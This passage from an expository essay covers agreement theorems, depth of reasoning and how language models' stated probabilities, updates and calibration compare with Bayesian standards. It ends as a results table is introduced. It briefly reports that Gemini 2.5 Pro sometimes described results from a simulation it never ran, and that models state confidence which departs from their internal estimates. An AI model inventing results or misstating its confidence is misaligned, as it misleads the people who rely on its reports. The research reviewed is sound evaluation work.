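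Hanson's blog post *A Model Disagreement* calculates such weights for two agents who take turns estimating a sum of many independent clues. Before each report, the speaker receives a new clue. It remembers only that clue and both agents' last reports, and it makes a random error in combining them, called *thinking noise*. Both agents know how noisy each of them is and correct for it. The table shows the weights after ten reports, when each agent's clues have a variance of 1.

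| Variance of thinking noise | A's weight on its own last report | A's weight on B's | B's weight on its own | B's weight on A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A 1, B 1 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| A 1, B 4 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Agents without noise ignore their own last report, because the other's reply already includes everything in it. With noise, an agent still uses its own last report, because the other agent may have garbled it. Even so, when the two are equally noisy, each gives the other's report more weight than its own. When agent B is noisier than agent A, both favour A's report. A gives it about twice the weight of B's, and B gives it three times the weight of its own.

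Deciding what to do is harder when the other agent will not update at all. A reply to Cowen and Hanson published by Econlib (2015) argues that Aumann's theorem applies only if both parties reason about their own fallibility. Its example is Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984*, who decides that he must be the mad one because his interrogator, O'Brien, has already considered and rejected every idea Winston could have. According to the reply, Winston underestimates himself, and O'Brien's use of torture is further evidence against O'Brien's credibility.

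The theorem requires both agents to update, so Winston cannot infer from it that he should adopt O'Brien's opinion. But a stubborn agent's report can still contain evidence. Suppose A and B each use one of the two independent tests from an earlier section, which are each right 80% of the time, for an event with a prior probability of 1/2. A's test is positive, and A reports a probability of 0.8 and will never change its mind. B's test is negative, which alone would give 0.2. If B trusts A's first report, B should move to 0.5, because the two tests are equally reliable. B has no reason to move further to 0.8 just because A keeps repeating it.

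## When agents reason about each other to different depths

Even if B is certain that A is listening, B may miss what A's reports imply, because working this out can take many steps of reasoning about what A thinks B thinks. An agent's *depth of reasoning* is the number of such steps it carries out. The theorems for Bayesian agents assume unlimited depth. Economists have also modeled agents with limited depth, mainly to explain how people play games that are new to them.

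### Levels of reasoning

Many of these models go back to a guessing game. Rosemarie Nagel ran the first experiment with it in 1995, according to Lin's *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022). Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is 2/3, the target cannot be above 67, so nobody should pick a higher number. If nobody does, the target cannot be above 45. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, but almost nobody in the experiment picked 0.

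Nagel explained the actual choices by sorting players into levels. Level-0 players pick at random, so their choices average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33, and a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22. A *level-k agent* assumes the others reason exactly one step less deeply than it does.

In 2004, Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a variant, the *cognitive hierarchy*, in which an agent expects a mix of all the levels below its own. It knows the relative frequencies of these levels but wrongly believes that no other agent reasons as deeply as it does. If levels 0 and 1 are equally common, a level-2 player in the guessing game expects an average of about 42 and picks 28. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, points out that as the level rises, a cognitive-hierarchy agent's beliefs about the others approach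 the true mix of levels, while a level-k agent's beliefs move away from any fixed mix.

An agent at a low level may still be able to reason deeply. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) treats the level as a label for what an agent believes about others. The agents are rational, each believes that the others have lower labels than its own, and both of these facts are common belief among them. An agent labelled k then never needs more than k steps of reasoning, and its choices are almost always the same as those of a cognitive-hierarchy agent at level k. An agent's choices alone therefore cannot show whether it is unable to reason further or sees no need to.

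Evidence that A listens will help the two agents agree if B underestimates A. It will not help if B cannot follow the implications, in which case B needs a message that takes fewer steps to interpret.

### From games to belief reports

The level models describe how agents choose actions in games. Applying them to belief reports requires three further assumptions.

The first assumption is that a level-0 agent reports the posterior it gets from its own evidence and then repeats it. In games, level-0 players usually act at random, but a random report would contain no evidence. The second assumption is that agents try to make each report as accurate as possible, so they state the probability they actually hold. The third is that a listener at level k ≥ 1 works out what a level-(k − 1) speaker would have reported in each state and rules out the states where that differs from what it heard. If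 no state fits, it ignores the report.

The nine-state dialogue illustrates what follows from these assumptions, though the calculation does not come from the literature on levels. A's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and B's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1. A has reported 1/3, B has replied 1/2, and A has reported 1/3 again.

| B's level | What B thinks A's second report would be in state 4 | B's probability after the second 1/3 | Do they agree? |
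|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B does not consider this | 1/2 | no |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | no |
| 2 or higher | 1 | 1/3 | yes |

A level-1 B thinks A repeats itself whatever B says, so B learns nothing from the repetition and stays at 1/2 forever. A level-2 B thinks that A is at level 1 and that A therefore takes B's reports into account. If so, A would have reported 1 in state 4, so the level-2 B rules that state out and moves to 1/3. Levels above 2 make no difference here, because there is nothing more to infer from the dialogue.

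### When the other agent is shallower than assumed

The level-2 B is right only if A actually listens. A level-0 A would also report 1/3 twice in state 4, but B would still rule out that state and move to 1/3. The event happens in half of the four states B started with, so B's original 1/2 was the better answer, and B's extra step of reasoning brings the two into agreement by making B less accurate.

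The next table gives B's mean squared error over states 1 to 4, which B cannot tell apart at the start. In the middle row, B is a level-2 cognitive-hierarchy agent that thinks A is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. This B moves to 3/7, as calculated in the previous section.

| What B assumes about A | Error if A only repeats itself | Error if A listens |
|---|---|---|
| A is at level 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
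| A is equally likely to be at level 0 or 1 | 0.255 | 0.173 |
| A is at level 1 | 0.278 | 0.167 |

B gains 0.083 from the first row to the last if A listens, and loses 0.028 if A does not. The mixed assumption gives B most of the gain and almost none of the loss. However, it leaves a permanent gap between 3/7 and 1/3 when A listens and the state is 1, 2 or 3. A designer who judged the agents only by whether they agreed would prefer the last row whether or not A listens.

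In Lin's *dynamic* cognitive hierarchy, which he developed with Thomas Palfrey, agents learn about each other's levels and private information during a single interaction, and the two kinds of belief become linked. For example, after A's second 1/3, the mixed B in the table still considers state 4 possible, but only if A is level 0. Lin also proves that agents in this model can rule out some levels but can never rule out any private information the others might have, because a level-0 player acts at random and might do anything. The level-0 agent in the illustration is more predictable, so a level-1 B may hear a report it considered impossible, such as A reporting 1 in state 4.

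### The far end of the chain

Two steps are enough in this dialogue, but others require more. The second section described a longer stalemate with the same cells, the event {1, 5, 9} and the true state 1. A kept reporting 1/3 and B kept reporting 1/4 until B moved to 1/3. Under the assumptions above, B makes that move only if it is at level 4 or higher.

Four is also the number of links at which a chain of "knows that" about the agents' posteriors first fails. Before anyone speaks, A's posterior is 1/3 in every state, and B's is 1/4 in every state but 9, where it is 1. B thinks the state might be 4. In state 4, A would think it might be 6, in state 6, B would think it might be 8, and in state 8, A would think it might be 9. In the version with 10,000 states, the first failure comes at 198 links, and B must be at level 198 or higher to learn from it. The two posteriors in that version are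 1/100 and 1/101, so a shallower B loses very little.

Rubinstein's email game, described in the first section, is the best-known case in which the end of such a chain matters. In Strzalecki's version, two generals must each decide whether to attack an enemy that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is weak and both generals attack, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2, and a general who holds back gets 0. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is weak. If the enemy is weak, the emails start, and each one goes missing with a small probability ε.

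The generals could safely attack together if the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, but if they reason about each other to unlimited depth, both hold back after any finite number of emails.

Strzalecki shows that limited depth can change this. Suppose level-0 generals always attack. A level-1 general holds back only if no email has arrived, or, for the first general, if the enemy is strong. Now consider a deeper first general who has had no reply to his last email. Either the email went missing, which has probability 1/(2 − ε), or the reply did. Let w be the probability he gives to the second general being at a level that would hold back if the email had gone missing. If every other level attacks in both cases, his expected gain from attacking is

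1 − 3w/(2 − ε),

because being left to attack alone turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 2. He attacks if w is below (2 − ε)/3, which is just under 2/3.

A level-k general gives all the weight to the level just below his, so w is 1 and he holds back. The number of emails he needs grows with his level, so no number is enough for every level. A first general at level k attacks only after his computer has sent more than k/2 emails, which means six at level 10 and 51 at level 100. A cognitive-hierarchy general at level 2 who thinks levels 0 and 1 are equally common has a w of 1/2, so he attacks after one email. The generals above him then no longer have anyone below them to worry about, which stops the chain of reasons for holding back.

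Strzalecki's main theorem generalises this. If agents at high levels do not put too much probability on others being nearly as deep, with the same limit of (2 − ε)/3, there is an equilibrium with some fixed number of emails after which generals at every level attack. This holds even if up to a third of the generals have unlimited depth and know how rare they are. The result therefore depends on what agents believe about others' depth, not simply on everyone having limited depth.

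The result also depends on how level-0 generals behave. It still holds if they wait for any fixed number of emails before attacking. But if they toss a coin, as level-0 players do in many models, a level-1 general expects to lose by attacking and holds back. Strzalecki's theorem requires level-0 generals to attack with a probability above 2/3.

Experiments fit this picture only at first. Strzalecki cites results that Camerer reported in 2003 for a version of the game that capped the number of emails. Subjects played several times with changing partners. In the early rounds, everyone who had seen six or more messages attacked. In later rounds, the number of messages people wanted before attacking rose until it passed the cap. They may have learned to reason more deeply, or come to expect deeper reasoning from others.

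The email game is about coordinating actions rather than agreeing on probabilities. Once the second general receives an email, both are certain that the enemy is weak, so they have nothing left to disagree about. They do better by ignoring the far end of the chain, which only gives them reasons to mistrust each other. Limited depth has the opposite effect in the long stalemates, which are a closer counterpart for beliefs, because there the far end contains the evidence that would bring the agents to agreement. A shallow B behaves as if the two posteriors were already common knowledge and sees no reason to change its own.

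### Common belief without long chains

People can't easily follow a sentence with five or six nested uses of "knows that", but two people who make eye contact easily understand that they both know they have done so. Kets (2012) builds a model that allows for both in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*. She uses "belief" to mean certainty that may be mistaken, and *common belief* is common knowledge with belief in place of knowledge.

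In such models, a *type* fully describes an agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about the other agent's type. In the standard framework, which Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, a type assigns a probability to everything the other agent might believe, however long the chain of beliefs about beliefs. Kets allows coarser types, which group some of the other agent's types together and assign a probability only to the group.

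Suppose Ann and Bob are considering whether a good has a high value. Ann is certain that it does, and certain that Bob thinks so too. Two of Bob's possible types think the value is high, but one believes that Ann agrees and the other believes that she does not. Ann does not distinguish between these two types. She therefore has beliefs about the value and about Bob's opinion of it, but none about whether Bob thinks she agrees. Kets says Ann's type has a depth of 2.

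Ann can still have beliefs about a longer chain if the chain reduces to something simpler. If she and Bob make eye contact, every type of Bob that she considers possible believes that they are making eye contact, believes that she believes it, and so on. This endless chain is true exactly when both believe they are making eye contact, so Ann can think about that condition instead of going through the chain link by link.

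Kets generalises this with *public events*, which both agents believe have happened whenever they happen, such as an announcement that both agents hear and see each other hear. If a public event implies some fact, the fact becomes common belief even among agents of limited depth. These agents may be unable to consider the statement "we both believe that we both believe the fact" by itself, but they can consider it together with the announcement. The endless list of conditions and the existence of a suitable public event are equivalent in the standard framework, but not for agents of limited depth, for whom the public event is enough. Common belief is therefore easier to reach than if it required the whole list.

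Aumann's proof relies on the public event rather than the list. It averages over M, the smallest set that is common knowledge, and agents don't have to work through a chain of "knows that" for the averaging to hold. So limited depth of this kind does not by itself undermine the theorem. The problem comes earlier, when the agents talk. A's second report of 1/3 is a public event, so it is common belief that A said it. But A did not announce that this rules out state 4, so B has to infer it by working out what A would have concluded from B's own report. If A stated its evidence directly, as in the previous section, B would not need that step.

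Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, proves that a shallow agent in a game can't always be modeled as an ordinary Bayesian with less evidence. For any set of finite-depth types and any set of standard types, there is a game in which the standard types have an equilibrium with no counterpart among the finite-depth ones. In that equilibrium, the players' actions depend on long chains of belief, and a finite-depth agent can't calculate the payoff from such a strategy. The proof uses games built for the purpose, so modeling shallow agents this way might still work for simple belief reports.

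### Limited computing power and trade

Agents may also lack the computing power to carry out complicated strategies. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) ask whether this could lead agents with a common prior to trade, even though different private information alone would not.

In Li and Deng's model, two agents play a simple game repeatedly. Each commits in advance to an endless sequence of actions that eventually repeats, because a program with fixed memory can only produce sequences of this kind. The length of the repeating part, its *period*, measures the agent's computing power. An agent's overall payoff is its average payoff per round. At first, each agent must use its full power, so an agent with power 3 must use a sequence that repeats every three rounds.

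The main example is *matching pennies*, in which each agent shows heads or tails. The first agent wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose the first agent repeats heads, tails, and the second repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, each position in the first sequence is paired once with each position in the second, so each agent's sequence looks to the other like random play with fixed frequencies. The first agent wins half the rounds and could win two thirds by always showing tails, a gain of only 1/6 per round on average. With longer periods, the agents can bring the frequencies closer to an even split and make the possible gain as small as they like.

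If both sequences have the same period, each position in one always meets the same position in the other. Either agent could then win every round by choosing the right reply at each position. At least one of them wins no more than half the time, so it could raise its win rate by at least 1/2 by changing its sequence, however long the period.

Li and Deng prove a general version of this contrast for agents whose powers grow without limit while the relative difference between those powers shrinks to zero. Such agents can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game exactly when, from some point on, their powers always differ slightly. If their powers are identical, they fail in some games. When agents may also use less than their full power, small differences no longer help in matching pennies, because the agent with the longer period can shorten it to match the other's. At least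 one agent can then always gain 1/3 or more.

Li and Deng interpret an equilibrium as no trade and the lack of one as trade, reasoning that agents who can always do better will keep adjusting. They conclude that equally powerful AI agents may trade more than slightly unequal ones. But the agents in the model don't trade anything. They have no private information, hold no beliefs about an uncertain event and exchange no messages. They also commit to their sequences at the outset, so the adjusting happens outside the model. An agent with a genuine source of randomness could also avoid the problem by tossing a coin in every round.

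The result therefore has little bearing on whether agents that exchange beliefs will agree. In matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, each agent wants to be unpredictable, a motive that agents rewarded for accuracy don't have. If both agents won when the coins matched, two equally powerful agents could show heads forever and neither would want to change. Aaronson's sampling procedure is more relevant to belief exchange, because its agents have limited computing power and do reach agreement, though only with an enormous amount of computation.

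### How people infer from what others do not say

Experimenters have tested whether people make the inference that a level-2 B makes from what another agent would have done if the facts were different. In the *dirty faces game*, each of two players has a clean or a dirty face and sees only the other's. If at least one face is dirty, the experimenter announces this publicly. In each period, players may claim that their own face is dirty. A correct claim earns a reward that shrinks each period, and a wrong one costs money. Given the odds, guessing isn't profitable on average.

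A player who sees a clean face should claim at once. If both faces are dirty, both players should wait in the first period. Each can then reason that the other would have claimed after seeing a clean face, so both should claim in the second period. The other player's silence conveys information, as A's repetition of 1/3 does.

Lin reports that in the first two experiments, by Weber in 2001 and by Bayer and Chan in 2007, about half of the subjects failed to carry out even two steps of reasoning. The failures persisted in a later experiment by Grehl and Tutić, which paired people with fully rational computer players. If the subjects believed what they were told about the computers, doubts about the other player cannot fully explain the failures. Errors were much less common in a study by Choo and Zhou, who selected participants through a market.

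Lin's model predicts that deeper reasoners will work out sooner that their face is dirty. A level-2 player thinks the other might be claiming at random, so one period of silence is only weak evidence that the player's own face is dirty. Each further silent period makes random play less likely, until the player is confident enough to claim. The model fit Bayer and Chan's data significantly better than a cognitive hierarchy in which players do not learn each other's levels. It fit about as well as a model in which players have consistent beliefs but sometimes make mistakes, so limited depth is not the only possible explanation for the players' behavior.

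### How people respond to repeated reports

*Public and private information* (McKelvey and Page, 1990) reports the classic experiment on repeated exchange. Subjects received private information and acted on it. The experimenters then announced a statistic summarising everyone's actions, and the subjects revised their beliefs and acted again. Perfect Bayesians would continue until they reached common knowledge and had pooled all their information. The subjects roughly followed this prediction, but they learned less efficiently than Bayesians would and pooled only part of what they knew.

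*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) describes a larger test, with 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico City. Participants in groups of seven tried to work out which of two possibilities was true. Each person received one private signal and guessed, then in each later round saw the previous guesses of their neighbours in a network and guessed again.

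Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. Bayesians infer what they can from their neighbours' guesses, allowing for the possibility that some neighbours are not Bayesian. *DeGroot* learners, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, adopt the majority view among the guesses they last saw. DeGroot learners can get stuck on a wrong guess if they form a *clan*, a group in which each member has more links inside the group than outside it. Suppose three DeGroot learners are all linked to one another and each has one link to an outsider. If all three start with the wrong guess, each sees a majority for it in every round, so they never change their minds.

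| Behaviour | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a wrong guess shared by the clan when Bayesians would have changed it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Not copying a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacting to neighbours after learning which signal most people received | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacting to someone who sees nothing they do not see themselves | 93.1% | 61.4% |

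The first two kinds of behaviour are mistakes only if everyone is Bayesian and knows it. Someone surrounded by DeGroot learners might have good reason to behave in these ways. The last two are mistakes however the others learn, because those guesses contain no new information.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimate from the full pattern of guesses that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are large, at 13 and 18 percentage points, so the students' share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 86%. But the students came closer to Bayesian behaviour on all four measures, so how people learn from one another seems to vary a lot between populations.

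The size of the group may matter too. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi, Gale and Kariv with networks of three people, whose behaviour was consistent with Bayesian learning. In another experiment, by Corazzini and colleagues, people in networks of four exchanged numerical estimates and counted the same evidence more than once. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) cites work by Enke and Zimmermann in which people neglected the overlap between sources even in very simple settings.

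The level-1 B infers too little from A's repetition because it thinks A would have repeated itself in any case. A DeGroot learner double counts, inferring too much from a repeated guess because it treats old evidence as new. B's mistake keeps two agents from agreeing when they should, while double counting can lead a whole group to agree on the wrong answer.

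## Which of the theorems' conditions language models meet

Given a text called the prompt, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. Software draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The computation depends on the model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. Nobody writes a prior or a partition into a model, so researchers have to infer from its answers whether it behaves as if it had them. Their results go out of date quickly, so a score for a model from 2024 or 2025 is weak evidence about one from late 2026.

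### Samples and beliefs

Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to language models because they have no beliefs. A posterior is the probability of an event in the world, but a model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. A model may write that the chance of rain is 70% because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. If it changes its answer during a debate, it does so because its prompt now includes the other side's reply. Konigsberg considers this a new computation, not a revised belief.

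Konigsberg then separates two kinds of disagreement. In *genuine disagreement*, two agents with a common prior have observed different things, so each can learn from the other's posterior. In *pseudo-disagreement*, two models answer the same prompt differently, or one model's random samples differ. Konigsberg holds that pseudo-disagreement is evidence about the models, not about the world. Agreement between models would then confirm little, because similar training may have given them the same tendencies. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) argues that a single model's samples may likewise agree only because its training favours a familiar answer.

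The argument about information assumes that the models have the same prompt. Suppose instead that one copy of a model reads a patient's scan report and another reads the examining doctor's notes. Their evidence differs in just the way partitions describe, and the first copy can learn something about the notes from the second copy's estimate. Agents that search different databases or run different experiments can learn from each other's estimates in the same way.

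Different training can also amount to different evidence, though Konigsberg classifies it as a difference between functions. If one model's training data include the result of an election and the other's end a month before the vote, their different answers about who won are informative about the election. An answer is evidence to an observer if it varies with the truth. Konigsberg remarks that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold, but its reading is still evidence about the temperature. The results on conversation calibration don't require belief either, only that reports match outcomes on average.

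The argument is most convincing for two samples from one model with one prompt, where neither sample reflects an observation that the other lacks.

Konigsberg also says that beliefs need a subject with a stake in the outcome. Aumann's proof requires numbers that behave like conditional probabilities, not such a subject, so the practical question is whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent, respond to evidence and guide its decisions.

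### Whether one number predicts a model's decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number could account for a language model's many different answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Three required it to estimate how likely the event was, and 13 required a decision that depended on it.

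Their statistical model gives each case a hidden belief z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision,

log odds of deciding yes = α + β × (log odds of z), with β > 0.

α and β can differ from question to question, but a higher belief must always make "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

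The decisions also came in equivalent versions. A model was told to act if the probability was above one third, or that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that wins two points or loses one. An agent that maximises expected value should act above the same probability in all of these versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet. The strongest models showed almost none of these differences.

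Other research is less favourable. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues in which well-calibrated confidence did not always lead to consistent actions. It also cites 2026 work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of those the user specified. The second finding concerns preferences more than beliefs, since an agent can be sure of its probabilities and still ignore the user's preferences.

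### Coherence within and across chats

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that numbers that guide decisions may still break the rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent's own probabilities lead it to accept even though it is certain to lose. For example, an agent that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets, one on each outcome, that can return at most 1.

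Filbry and colleagues asked language models for the probabilities of future events in 30 scenarios. They checked whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to one, whether a broader event was at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the related questions in one chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30. So the models can apply the rules when their earlier answers are in the same chat, but their answers in separate chats do not come from one consistent set of probabilities.

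A similar problem appears in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), where models rated their confidence in each of four exclusive options. Depending on the measure of confidence, the four ratings added up to an average of 135% to 243% when a user had proposed the answers, and 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own. Cowen and Hanson's requirement of indexical independence rules out trusting an answer more because it is one's own.

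*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' probabilities from their internal activity. These probabilities, too, were rarely exactly coherent, but they were close enough for the theory to remain useful. Approximate coherence may be enough for agreement results if the errors are small compared with the gap ε that the agents are trying to close.

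### Copies of one model and different models

Two copies with the same weights and prompt compute the same probabilities for the next word. Konigsberg grants that this is as close to a common prior as a non-Bayesian system can come. However, the results from separate chats show that the copies share a rule for turning prompts into answers, and that rule need not correspond to any single prior. If the prompts differ in wording as well as in evidence, the copies may start from different probabilities.

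Copies can also diverge because each writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning is partly random. Smolin and Wilder had a model reason several times about the same case, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. With Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, typically about half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. One copy's answers still helped predict another copy's decisions, but usually less well than they predicted its own.

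In Aumann's framework, an agent already knows everything that follows from its evidence, so this variation cannot arise. It is closer to the thinking noise in Hanson's model. Two copies that reason differently from the same documents have the same evidence but make different errors, and averaging several samples should reduce those errors to the extent that they are independent.

Two different models are much less likely to have a common prior, even if they learned from the same data, because other things also determine a prior. Suppose two simple programs see the same ten coin tosses, seven of them heads. One gives heads a probability of 0.7, the observed frequency. The other first adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, which gives 8/12, or about 0.67. Language models trained on the same text can differ in their design, random starting weights and later fine-tuning, and Konigsberg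 notes that a different starting point alone is enough to produce different output probabilities.

A designer can sometimes give models a common prior by writing it into the prompt. Filbry and colleagues did this in an invented world of proteins, telling each model the initial probability of every type of protein and how each experiment behaves. Nobody can write down the whole prior for an open question, such as whether a policy will work. On such questions, models from different developers are more likely to agree through calibration against shared outcomes than through a common prior.

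### Whether models revise probabilities correctly

One way to test updating is to ask for each part of Bayes' rule separately. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for the probability of an outcome X, of some evidence E, of E if X is true, of E if X is false, and of X given E. The last answer should equal

P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X))].

If a model gives X a probability of 0.3, and gives E a probability of 0.8 when X is true and 0.2 when X is false, its probability for X given E should be about 0.63. The test checks only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model can pass it while being wrong about how strong the evidence is.

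*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between the updates that models made and the updates that Bayes' theorem implied, given the models' other answers. Across five families of open models, the correlation was higher for larger and more capable models. A high correlation shows that a model updates more when it should, but a model whose updates were always half the correct size could still have a perfect correlation.

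Filbry and colleagues used a stricter standard. Their invented world had eight types of protein and six experiments, and a program calculated the exact posterior after every result. Without written reasoning, all five models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, ended up assigning the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. When three of the models could reason first, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian program.

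In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so an agent has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run a simulation, and sometimes reported results from one it had never run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

In both versions, the prompt gives the strength of every piece of evidence, whereas with real questions the agent has to judge that strength itself. Filbry and colleagues came closer to real questions with a game of twenty questions about animals, in which they assessed each model against its own estimates of how likely each answer was. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

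The form of the evidence can also matter. To an ideal observer, 64 coin tosses and a count of the heads are equivalent. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared models that had seen the individual tosses with models that had seen only the summary, matching them on their current estimate, and then showed both the same sixteen new observations. In five of six models run locally, the two estimates moved apart, with one shifting between 1.6 and 2.5 times as far as the other. Two agents can therefore report the same probability and still disagree after seeing the same new evidence, because one had earlier seen individual observations and the other a summary.

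### Predictable revisions

Aaronson's argument relied on the fact that a Bayesian agent cannot predict which way its estimate will move next, which statisticians call the *martingale property*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test that does not need correct answers. Across many questions, they fitted a straight line,

change in belief = M × (initial belief) + constant.

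For a Bayesian, M is zero on average. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative M means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

They tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, type of question and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for questions about values from an online debating forum. At 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains about 0.08 in one step of reasoning relative to one that starts at 0.1. Forecasts tended to be less accurate when M was further from zero. Predictions of which papers a conference would accept showed no clear link between M and accuracy, which He and colleagues attribute to noise in the conference's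 decisions.

M can be positive even without biased reasoning. Suppose a forecaster says 60% about events that happen 80% of the time and 40% about events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will tend to raise the first number and lower the second, even if the forecaster follows Bayes' rule exactly. The score therefore tests the initial probabilities and the updating together. This is a smaller drawback for the agreement results, because the limit on how often agents disagree over many real cases also requires a prior that matches how often those cases arise.

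Measurement error is a less likely explanation. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to agents that receive experimental results, and points out that noise biases the test by lowering M, because a belief measured too high by chance will usually measure lower the next time. Independent noise of this kind would have made the entrenchment that He and colleagues found look smaller than it was.

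*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines a version of the property for a model that answers one question repeatedly with its earlier answers in the prompt. Those answers contain no new observations of the world, so they should not shift the model's probabilities in a predictable direction. In 2024, Falck and colleagues reported that language models of the time violated the property.

### Stated probabilities and repeated answers

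Reports must be honest and calibrated to support agreement on the truth. Researchers often compare a model's stated confidence in an answer with how often it gives that answer when asked repeatedly, but the two need not match even for a perfect forecaster. If the chance of rain is 30%, a perfect forecaster asked whether it will rain should answer "no" every time, but its stated confidence in that answer should be 70%.

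Answer frequencies are more useful for problems with a definite solution, where wrong answers tend to vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined them for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on a set of mathematics problems. Answers that the model gave rarely were almost always wrong, and those it gave nearly every time were usually right. For answers in between, frequency was a poor guide to correctness. So, contrary to Konigsberg's general claim, even samples from one model with one prompt can help identify the correct answer, although they do not draw on different evidence.

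Small models' stated confidence is often misleading. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of a model's probabilities over possible next words distinguishes right from wrong answers much better. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that models internally represent how likely they are to be right separately from the confidence they state. Such a model's report leaves out relevant information that the model has, which violates the assumption of honest reporting even if nobody intended to deceive.

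Smolin and Wilder's result for GPT-5.6 Terra is more encouraging, but it concerns whether the model's stated probabilities predict its decisions. Probabilities that do so may still be too high or too low compared with what happens. None of these single-model tests measures conversation calibration, which depends on what a partner has just said.

### How deeply models reason about others

The agreement procedure often requires an agent to learn from what another agent did not say. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested this with puzzles related to the dirty faces game. Each of ten people either has or lacks a hidden status, such as having reached a final. An announcer says that at least a certain number of them have it, and in each round everyone says whether they know their own status. The model plays one of the ten and must work out its own status from the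 others' answers.

In the standard version, everyone sees everyone else's status, and a simple formula gives the answer. Most of the models did well on it, even when Gabay and colleagues replaced the familiar story with a new one. In the other version, each person sees a random selection of the others, so the model has to track who could have known what. Accuracy fell sharply for every model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasoning version of Qwen3. The second version better matches agents with different evidence, since their partitions are rarely as regular as those in the standard version.

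*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that older tests exaggerate how deeply models reason. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers. But if all four people watched the cake being moved and saw each other watching, that one event, which is public in Kets's sense, settles every layer, and a model can answer without working through the chain. In one widely used test, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions required a separate event for each layer.

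You and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that do require one. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly in October 2026 when it answered directly.

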